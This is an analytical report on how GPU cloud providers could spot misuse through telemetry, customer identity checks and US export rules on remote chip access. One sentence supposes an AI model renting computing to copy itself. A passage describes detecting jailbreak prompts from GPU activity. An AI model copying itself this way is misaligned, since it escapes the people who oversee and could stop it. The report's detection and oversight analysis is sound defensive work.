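Usage signals are by far the most useful against an undeclared training run, because the concern there is mostly how much compute the customer uses and for what type of workload. Heim and colleagues designed their proposal around that case and say it will work best for risks from large-scale training and deployment, not for all risks from AI. Usage signals are least useful against a sanctioned company, whose workload looks like anyone else's, so the provider has to find out who is behind the account.

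Usage signals may reveal more about stolen models than Heim and colleagues thought possible in 2024. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack called Energon, in which a program without administrator rights used a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify the family of the language model on the GPU and some of the model's design settings. NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators disable this telemetry on confidential machines and on GPUs divided between several users.

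A provider could in principle use the same method to look for a stolen model, if the developer supplied reference readings. A match would be fairly strong evidence if the model had an unusual design and only its developer should be running it. It would be weak evidence if the model belonged to a common family, since licensed copies and related public models might also match.

### Misuse on a few chips

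Heim and colleagues recommend that providers first filter workloads by size, so that they can ignore the vast majority. This spares most customers any scrutiny, but it also misses a lot of harmful work that is small.

Suppose a fraudster fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 20,000 sample messages of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. At six operations per parameter for each token, this takes:

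6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

A server with eight H100s would finish the job in less than half an hour at 34 percent utilisation. The job is about 24 million times smaller than the legal threshold of 10^26 operations, and about 240,000 times smaller than the cut-off of 10^24 that Seferis and Fist suggest for finding the pieces of a split training run.

Inference can stay below the filter for much longer. The same server running at full speed for a year would carry out at most 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of Seferis and Fist's cut-off. Yet even at 5 percent of its peak speed, it could run the fraudster's model to generate about 240 million tokens a day, enough for nearly half a million messages.

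The amount of computing is still somewhat relevant to harm. Heim and colleagues point out that, for inference, it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. But this helps a provider judge the risk only if the provider already knows the model is capable of harm, and providers usually don't know which model a customer is running.

A provider could drop the size filter, since workload classifiers also work on small jobs. Rahman and Tajdari included 42 runs of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. But detecting more small jobs would only give the provider a longer list of customers, most of them honest, without showing which ones to worry about.

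### Cryptocurrency mining, the favourable case

Mining a cryptocurrency means repeating a fixed calculation in the hope of earning new coins. The electricity can cost more than the coins are worth, so some criminals break into other people's computers and mine there. Unauthorised mining is abuse whatever the miner's purpose, so the owner of a hijacked machine only needs to establish that mining software is running and that nobody authorised it.

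An early experiment showed how recognisable this workload can be. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title) to record 28 kinds of event on the main processors of two laptops, such as memory accesses and wrongly predicted program branches. Each laptop mined one of 11 cryptocurrencies or did one of 11 other tasks, including video encoding, molecular simulation and Skype calls. They recorded each activity 50 times, taking ten readings a second for 30 seconds.

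A random forest made no errors on one laptop and was right 99.9 percent of the time on the other. Five-second recordings were enough for high accuracy. The random forest was still at least 99.7 percent accurate when the Bitcoin recordings in the test came from a mining program it had not seen, because every Bitcoin miner has to run the same core algorithm. The results carried over to other computers with the same processor but not to a different processor. The experiment used the same 11 other activities for fitting and testing, so it provides less evidence about false alarms on unfamiliar programs.

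Mining is easier to recognise than AI training partly because there are few mining algorithms and the important ones are all public. Gangwal and colleagues also argue that miners won't disguise their work, because any extra calculation slows the mining and reduces the profit. This seems too optimistic for hijacked machines, because a thief who pays nothing for electricity still makes money at half speed and might accept the slowdown to avoid being discovered.

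Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection supplements usage signals by scanning a virtual machine's memory when the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that. It works from the hypervisor, outside the customer's machine. It combines readings such as processor use and performance counters with the names of running programs and fingerprints of memory contents, and compares them with known cryptocurrency-mining software. A match identifies a program, which is much better evidence than high processor use.

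Google still examines the customer's memory in the case where the type of workload matters most. The service can't scan confidential virtual machines, and it has limited coverage of mining software for Windows. It is a security product that protects customers from intruders, and they can turn it off, so it is a poor check on a customer who mines deliberately.

A provider can look for the fingerprint of known mining software and could look for known stolen weights in a similar way, at least until someone modified them. Fraud and surveillance have no such fingerprint because the people responsible can use ordinary software.

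### Whether telemetry can reveal a malicious request

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions in AI regulation, includes the question of whether providers could tell from the high-level data they already collect if an inference workload involves malicious cyberactivity. No published result from 2025 or 2026 seems to answer this.

The closest is by Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, who detected harmful prompts from GPU activity without reading the text. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Different prompts use different experts, and an expert that receives more tokens needs more GPU threads (parallel strands of calculation). The method has three steps:

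1. While the model processes a prompt, count the threads that each expert uses.
2. Convert the counts into each expert's share of the work in its layer, and add measures of how evenly the layer spreads its work.
3. Select the measurements that best separate harmful from harmless prompts across several subjects, and combine them into a risk score.

They tested the detector on four open-weight models. Its AUROC was above 0.91 for kinds of harm that were new to it, and above 0.95 for unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

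This shows that GPU activity can carry information about the content of a request, which most work on classifying workloads has not tried to extract. But it falls far short of what a compute provider would need. Lv and colleagues assume that the company hosting the model cooperates and supplies separate readings for each request, and that the auditor has labelled recordings from controlled tests. A provider that only rents out the server would normally have neither, and on a busy service the readings from many users' requests would be mixed together. The results also cover harmful prompts in general, not cyberattacks in particular.

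There is also some doubt about what the detector recognises. In a preliminary test, Lv and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless versions made by replacing the harmful expressions and keeping the sentence structure. The readings largely separated the two groups, but they might only reflect vocabulary. The security firm and the criminal would use the same vocabulary, and if they sent the same prompt to the same model, the expected readings would be the same.

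### Evidence from outside the machine

An attack has to reach its target, and network records may show it leaving the provider's data centre. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* lists the warning signs that the company's threat-detection service looks for on rented machines. They include:

- contact with servers known to control networks of hijacked computers
- floods of outgoing traffic that could overwhelm a website
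- scans of other machines for open ports
- unexpected traffic on the port that mail servers use, a possible sign of spam
- requests for internet addresses associated with cryptocurrency

GuardDuty finds many of these in traffic logs and records of domain lookups, without reading the messages themselves. Some alerts depend on threat intelligence, meaning lists of addresses and domains that security researchers have already linked to attacks. Others compare a machine's activity with its own past, such as when it first uses the mail port. That comparison should be less informative for a server that someone rented yesterday to launch attacks.

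These alerts don't establish purpose either. AWS tells customers to check whether the activity was authorised and, if it was unexpected, to assume that someone has broken into the machine. A customer who mines cryptocurrency on purpose can suppress the mining alerts, and a security firm can suppress the alerts that its scans trigger.

The network signs are also signs of an attack in progress, which may not involve AI. If a criminal uses rented GPUs to write malware or phishing messages but sends them from elsewhere, the GPU provider sees only a small amount of text going back to its customer.

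In that case the provider must rely on others to notice the harm. A victim can report the address an attack came from, and the provider that owns the address can look up which customer was using it at the time. Heim and colleagues count such attribution after an incident among the main benefits of keeping records. They add that a provider could cut off a customer based on intelligence from law enforcement, without having detected anything itself.

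Outside reports arrive later than telemetry, and some will be mistaken or malicious. A provider needs its own records to check them, and it has to keep those records until the reports arrive. Crusoe's 30 days of telemetry would not cover an attack reported two months later.

### Microsoft's review of the Israeli defence ministry

In 2025, Microsoft twice investigated what Israel's Ministry of Defense was using Microsoft's services for, and reached different conclusions. The ministry buys software, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation.

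The first review followed concerns from employees and the public about media reports that the Israeli military was using Azure and AI to target civilians in Gaza. In May, after dozens of interviews with employees and a study of documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

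On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published a much more specific allegation, based on an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Human Rights Watch's (2025) summary, the intelligence unit known as Unit 8200 was using Azure to store and process vast quantities of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, announced a second review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with a technical consultancy, to conduct it.

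In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees on 25 September that investigators had examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He wrote that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content at any point. The review had nevertheless found evidence that supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

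Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which reports that the factual findings had not changed and that neither Microsoft nor its outside investigators had accessed the ministry's content. The Decoder points out that the content of the military data therefore remains unexamined. Microsoft has not said that it confirmed the surveillance. It found records consistent with parts of the allegation, gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and withdrew the services.

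Usage records mattered mainly as a check on someone else's allegation. A ministry that backs up its files and translates documents could just as well make heavy use of storage in the Netherlands together with AI services. The allegation gave investigators a reason to interpret those records differently. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

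Providers will rarely get that kind of help with misuse. The ministry was a large, named customer with a long-standing contract, and journalists found people willing to talk about what it was doing. Nobody is likely to investigate a fraudster renting a single server in the same way. Withdrawing the services also may not have ended the activity, since Microsoft cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

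Microsoft afterwards announced five changes, none of which adds monitoring of customers' machines. It is tightening its review of national-security work before signing contracts and re-examining how it handles security clearances in some countries. It will also review its policies periodically, give employees clearer guidance, and let them anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology.

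## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

Microsoft could review the Israeli ministry's use of its cloud because it knew which accounts were the ministry's. A provider doesn't know who is behind an account when the customer signs up with a rented postal address and a prepaid card. Banks have long used know-your-customer (KYC) checks to deal with the same problem, and researchers and governments have tried to extend these checks to companies that rent out AI chips.

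### Three separate checks

The provider has to check that the customer's identity is real. It can look up a company's name and number in an official register, or test whether a passport is genuine. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "validation".

The provider also has to establish that the customer holds the identity it claims, which NIST calls verification. Company registers are often public, so anyone can copy a real firm's details onto an order form. To catch this, the provider can phone the firm on a number from an independent source, require payment from a bank account in the firm's name, or compare a director's face with their passport photo.

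The hardest part is finding the customer's beneficial owner. A shell company, which is registered but has no business of its own, can pass both validation and verification because it exists and the person placing the order may really be its director. The provider can't tell from either fact whose money is behind the company.

Ownership often runs through several layers, and whether sanctions cover a customer can depend on how the law counts them. US Treasury sanctions extend to any company that is at least half owned by sanctioned parties, and the Treasury applies this test at each layer. Suppose a sanctioned company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns half of the customer. The sanctions cover the holding company and therefore the customer, even though multiplying the shares gives the sanctioned company only 30 percent of the customer. A provider that checked only the customer's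 direct shareholders would see the holding company but not its sanctioned owner.

Most US states don't ask who owns a company when they register it, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a newer duty to report their owners to the federal government. So to check who owns an American shell company, a provider mostly has to rely on documents that the customer supplies.

### What the answers add to usage signals

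A provider can learn about a job from power readings and network logs. Identity checks let it connect the job to a person or company, which helps in three ways.

Verifying identity makes it harder for one customer to pose as several when it splits a training run across accounts, and checking ownership can link the accounts of subsidiaries that are registered separately.

It can apply sanctions, which usage signals don't help with, by comparing the names of the customer and its owners with official lists.

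It can also trace responsibility after an attack. If nobody verified the account that launched it, the trail may end at a stolen card.

These checks make the provider's existing signals more useful, although they don't make it any better at telling training from inference. For example, signs of a large training run have different implications for a known AI developer than for a trading company that registered last month and has no engineers.

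### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government introduce one. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, high enough to spare developers who are not working at the frontier. Providers can work out each customer's total from their bills.
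2. Above the threshold, the provider collects information about the customer, looks for signs of fraud and keeps records.
3. The provider reports any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile written by the government, which can order it to refuse service.
4. The government revises the threshold regularly as training becomes more efficient.

They would put the scheme under the Department of Commerce and seek similar rules abroad, since customers could otherwise move to foreign providers. They focused mainly on model development and left large-scale inference for later work.

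Egan and Heim also argued that controlling rented computing has advantages over controlling chip sales. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, the government can't recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster. A provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies, which they expected to push those customers towards Chinese or other suppliers. They preferred a restriction on rentals above the threshold by companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence.

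A less familiar reason to check customers' identities is that doing so might stop an AI model from renting computing to copy itself, because the model would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

The scheme works only if few customers rent at this scale. That is a safe assumption at 10^26 operations, or about 38,000 H100s running for 90 days, but it becomes less safe each time the government lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

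Using a threshold to trigger the check is also somewhat circular. A provider has to add up a customer's usage across accounts to know that the customer has crossed the threshold, but it can't reliably link the accounts until it has checked who owns them. Someone who opens ten accounts under ten false names could stay below the threshold in each and never face a check. Egan and Heim recommend cooperation among providers and with the government to limit evasion. A light check on everyone who rents AI accelerators, and a full check on those above the threshold, would probably help more.

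### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department took up part of the idea within months. In January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a rule for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. They would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Mayer Brown (2024) compares the required programme to the one banks have long run. The proposal would also let the department block dealings with certain foreign persons or jurisdictions, and would require providers to report when foreign customers used their services to train large AI models.

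The draft defined a beneficial owner as someone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. Without the control test, a customer owned by five partners with 20 percent each would have no beneficial owner.

The rule never took effect. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order still supports the identity checks, and a later notice on GovInfo cites it without mentioning a revocation. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted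 in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

In May 2025 the Bureau turned from cloud providers to the companies that sell them chips. It published a list of "red flags" that an exporter must look into before going ahead with a sale. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), one red flag was supplying a cloud provider that would train AI models for companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The stated concern was that the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Even with this guidance, most of the industry understood the law to let a Chinese company rent advanced chips in Malaysia for ordinary commercial work.

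### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau closed much of that route with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is already binding, but the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. The Federal Register text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it covers the same chips.

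The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give restricted companies more than a set amount of computing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau will decide licence applications case by case.

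The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre would therefore cross the limit by giving restricted companies access to a 758th H100. Fewer chips are needed to cross it with newer hardware. National Law Review puts the figure at 334 for the B200 and 223 for the B300. With racks of 72 GB200 chips, the fifth rack crosses the limit.

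Multiplying by the number of bits makes the measure less sensitive to the number format. An H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both. The measure also counts the chips a customer can use, not the operations the customer runs, so a provider can get the total from the order without estimating utilisation.

Even so, 12 million TPP is a low limit compared with the thresholds for frontier training. At 34 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to carry out 10^26 operations. Seferis and Fist's method would put a customer on the inspection list at 3,100 H100s, about four times as many. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice and which the new rule formally rescinds, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Bureau may have chosen a lower limit partly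 because it wants to control the running of advanced models as well as their training, and a few hundred chips can serve a model to many users.

### Adding up sites and customers

The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several connected buildings. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes linked data centers as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

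The Bureau left it less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power its restricted customers rent. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. The Bureau's own explanation describes access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would use the combined total.

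Splitting rentals across unconnected operators is a bigger gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators with no links between their sites. Each operator would provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, but the customer would have 7,000 chips. Training one large model across ten sites would be awkward, but experiments, small training runs and inference would be little affected. If the customer connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, though the operators might not know. Closing this gap would take the kind of record-sharing that Seferis and Fist propose for split training jobs.

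### Parents, owners and intermediaries

The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The required checks must also establish whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The Bureau says this is to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in National Law Review.

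The tests for owners and for the ultimate parent can give different results. If a Beijing investor owns 40 percent of a Singapore company and the founders own the rest, the check should identify the investor as a direct or indirect owner, but the investor isn't obviously the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that companies should consider control as well as ownership when they identify a parent. Under that reading, the operator would have to look at board seats, voting rights and perhaps loans, which company registers often don't show.

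Intermediaries are even harder to check. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. The Bureau applies this to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Providing models is a very broad category: a Thai firm that rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot might have a few Chinese companies among its thousands of subscribers, and the published explanations don't make clear how much of its computing would then count towards the limit. The data centre couldn't identify these subscribers by measuring power use, so it would have to ask the Thai firm about its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give the data centre the right to ask.

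An older provision, § 744.23, adds a different test. Since 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. The Bureau now maintains that this always included chips in someone else's data centre if the restricted company used more than half of the computing there. The two tests catch different cases:

| Restricted company's share of a data centre | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the computing? |
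|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 H100s | No (0.95 million) | Yes |
| 1,000 of 10,000 H100s | Yes (15.8 million) | No |
| 1,000 of 1,500 H100s | Yes (15.8 million) | Yes |

The Bureau advises companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the Bureau's earlier guidance that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The bill has not become law, so a court might find that parts of the rule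 exceed the Bureau's authority.

### Duties on suppliers and on operators

Hardware suppliers and data-centre operators face the same limit at different times.

| | Supplier of chips or servers | Operator of a data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| When it has to check | Before it ships | For as long as it holds the chips |
| Whom it has to ask about | The data centre's customers and their owners | Its own customers, their owners, and the companies they train or provide models for |
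| When it needs a licence | If it knows the data centre gives or will give restricted companies more than the limit | If its service to restricted companies goes over the limit |
| Other duties | Keep records of the data centre's customer checks; warn the buyer that a later change of use needs a licence | Be able to show suppliers its customer checks; get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue significant existing service to restricted companies |

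The supplier's duty depends on what it knows, and under the export regulations "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. On its own, that standard would give suppliers a reason not to ask questions. Under the rule, suppliers are therefore expected to obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show that they lacked knowledge. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that they must also keep the records.

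If the data centre won't or can't supply the information, the supplier has to treat this as a red flag and presume that it has knowledge of the forbidden use. It can't ship without a licence until it has resolved the doubt. This gives operators a commercial reason to identify their customers, because an operator that keeps poor records may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

The operator's duty continues after delivery. The Bureau treats a change from permitted to forbidden use as a new transfer, even if the chips never move. This rule applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, with no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. So an operator has to watch for new orders from restricted companies and for changes of ownership. A Chinese takeover of an existing customer could immediately put it over the limit.

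The rule doesn't cover computing inside the United States because, as National Law Review explains, a chip in an American data centre hasn't been exported. The January 2024 proposal would require American providers to check their foreign customers, but it remains a proposal. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s therefore faces stricter federal checks in Kuala Lumpur than in Virginia, unless it is on a sanctions list. American providers may well run similar checks voluntarily, and they can't legally deal with sanctioned customers, but no general rule requires them to find out who owns the companies they serve.

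### Rules outside the United States

India has the closest equivalent. In April 2022 its computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and virtual private network (VPN) services to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of hire, the internet addresses used, the purpose of the service and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order is about cybersecurity, so it has no threshold for computing power and no provisions specific to AI. Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, responded by withdrawing their servers from India.

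The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to those who develop, sell or use AI systems, and doesn't require companies that rent out chips to verify their customers. Malaysia, one of the main places where Chinese companies have rented computing, plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would help the authorities find large clusters, but not identify the tenants.

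### An experiment with shell companies

Requiring checks doesn't guarantee that anyone carries them out. The best evidence comes from a field experiment that the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They studied firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to find out who their clients really are, so they are a reasonable comparison for compute providers under a KYC rule.

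The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries and varied them at random. Some came from a customer in a low-risk country such as Norway, while others suggested a link with corruption or terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers recorded whether each firm asked for identity documents and whether it wanted certified copies, which the standards call for.

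Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them less likely to comply. Firms were more careful with customers who seemed to have links to terrorism. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This may be because the havens had spent years under international pressure to supervise these firms, while American states had done little to supervise theirs.

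These percentages leave out firms that never answered, which makes the system look worse than it is, because some of those firms may have been refusing a suspicious customer. But the experiment measured only whether firms asked for documents, and a firm that asks may still accept a forgery, so the results also overstate how well the system works.

The number of firms a customer can try matters more than the average. If each firm that replies has a 22 percent chance of asking for nothing, a customer who hears back from ten has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that asks for nothing (1 − 0.78^10). A customer who needs a few hundred chips can also try several providers, since there are dozens of GPU clouds. The 2026 rule offers some protection because NVIDIA's chips reach nearly all of these companies through a small number of server makers, so a careless cloud provider would have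 to satisfy a supplier that risks penalties itself.

### Renting through someone else

Restricted companies have rented chips through intermediaries for years, often without breaking the law as most lawyers then understood it. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting access to NVIDIA A100 chips that it could not buy.

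Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents from China and reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS as the provider. They reached AWS through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, paid about $28,000 for an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. AWS's customer would have been the intermediary, so a check that stopped at the account holder would have found a real, registered company. A computing threshold would not have caught the purchase either, because $28,000 buys far too little computing to reach one.

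The case of INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, in 32 racks, and that INF Tech would use them. At 2,592,000 TPP per rack, the total is about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new limit. Nobody seems to have hidden the customer's identity. Better checks would have made no difference in 2025, because no clear rule prohibited the deal. Under the 2026 rule, the same deal would require a licence, and Indosat's server supplier would have to ask who the customer was.

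Corporate structure can obscure who controls a customer even when everyone uses real names. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large buyer of NVIDIA chips, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put it on an export blacklist. An identity check should establish whether a company like this is still controlled by its former parent, which a registration document can't show.

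The law on related companies is also changing. In 2025 the Bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended the change for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a new document extending it. Discovering that a listed company owns a customer is still important, but for now export law may not require the provider to act unless another rule applies, such as the one on remote access.

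### Can a provider investigate a few customers properly?

Supporters of KYC for computing can reply that the comparison with banks and incorporation firms is misleading. A compute provider has few very large customers and can investigate each one properly, whereas a bank has millions of clients and can spend only a little on each.

Compute providers can more easily afford to investigate their large customers than banks can afford to investigate all their clients. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a customer with 758 H100s pays about $13 million a year. A $50,000 investigation of its owners, with interviews and site visits, would cost less than half a percent of that. A bank that spent as much on each of a million clients would need $50 billion. A large GPU customer is also harder to fake than a shell company. It signs long contracts, sends engineers to sort out technical problems and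 needs investors or revenue to pay the bill, whereas the incorporation firms in the experiment had only an email to judge by.

The reply is strongest for frontier training. Only a handful of organisations can rent 38,000 H100s, so a provider that didn't know who was behind such an order would have to be deliberately avoiding finding out. At the Bureau's limit there are many more customers to examine, but probably still few enough to check carefully.

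Incentives are a more serious problem than cost. The customers who most deserve an investigation also bring in the most money, and the incorporation firms became less careful when a client offered to pay more. A small GPU cloud that gets half its revenue from one customer has a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation of who owns that customer. A server maker that wants to sell the cloud more chips has a similar incentive, to a lesser degree. Outside audits and penalties would help more than a longer questionnaire.

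Resellers weaken the argument that a provider has few enough large customers to check thoroughly. A provider may have only 20 large customers, but if five of them rent the chips out again, the actual users could number in the thousands. The provider can investigate those five thoroughly and still know nothing about their customers. It could require resellers to run the same checks on their own customers and pass on the results for those above a certain size, which is roughly what the 2024 proposal would have required of American providers' foreign resellers. But each reseller would then be in the same position as the incorporation firms, with many small clients, thin margins and little to gain from turning any of them away.

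## Asking customers for their purposes and credentials

A provider that knows who a customer is and who owns it still doesn't know what the customer wants the computing for, so the next step is to ask. The provider can request a declaration, which is the customer's own statement of what it will do, for instance run a chatbot on 2,000 GPUs until June. It can also request credentials, which are evidence from someone else, such as a licence, a university affiliation, or proof that the customer has told a regulator about a large training run.

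Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect both purposes and credentials. Under their scheme, a large customer would give a high-level description of its purpose and, if it rents the computing out to others, details of those users. If the safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 became law, the provider would also ask the customer to confirm that it had carried them out. They conceded that a stated purpose is hard to verify without looking at the customer's data.

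Credentials are easier to check because the provider can contact the issuer:

| Credential | Who can confirm it | What the confirmation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a regulated activity | The authority that issued it | Whether this job falls under the licence |
| Affiliation with a university or company | The institution, through contact details the provider found itself | Whether the institution knows about the project |
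| Proof that a regulator was notified | The regulator | Whether the notice was accurate |
| Permission to test a company's security | The company | Whether the customer stays within the agreed targets |

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers withhold machines until the developer proves that it has notified the government. The European Union already requires a notice that would serve this purpose. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, and a provider could ask for a copy. But few countries license AI development as such, so most honest customers have no official document to show.

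### How much an answer is worth

An answer is informative only if harmful and harmless customers tend to answer differently. The exact rule is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the number of concerning customers divided by the number of harmless ones, before anyone answers. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a concerning customer gives a certain answer, divided by the probability that a harmless customer gives it.

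Suppose that 1 percent of large customers are concerning, and that 40 percent of those customers and 10 percent of the others can't supply a credential that the provider can check. The prior odds that a customer is concerning are 1 to 99. Failure to supply a credential has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 10 = 4, so it raises the odds to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4 percent that the customer is concerning.

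In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 customers are concerning, and 40 of them fail the check, as do 990 of the 9,900 harmless customers. So 40 of the 1,030 customers who fail, or about 4 percent, are concerning. Passing the check is even less informative. It lowers the probability that a customer is concerning from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent, because 60 of the 100 concerning customers also pass. There seem to be no published figures for real compute customers.

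If both groups answer alike, the ratio is 1 and the provider has learned nothing. An open question about purpose probably comes close to this. A fraudster who wants to fine-tune a model to write scam messages can say it is for customer service, as can a company for which that is true. Asking for more detail doesn't help much if the fraudster can make it up.

Some answers are credible because they go against the customer's interest. A customer that says it is training a model takes on whatever duties come with training, so it has little reason to say so falsely. It is therefore reasonable that Seferis and Fist, in their method, accept a declaration of training without checking it.

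### Checking a declaration against the machines

A customer's declaration of purpose is also useful even if nobody believes it, because the provider can check whether the machines behave as the customer said they would. That is much easier than working out what the customer is doing with no declaration to test.

Heim and colleagues describe a four-step process. The first three steps produce a workload classifier for the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model. In the fourth, when a customer requests one of these configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration of the intended use, and checks the declaration by classifying the workload that actually runs.

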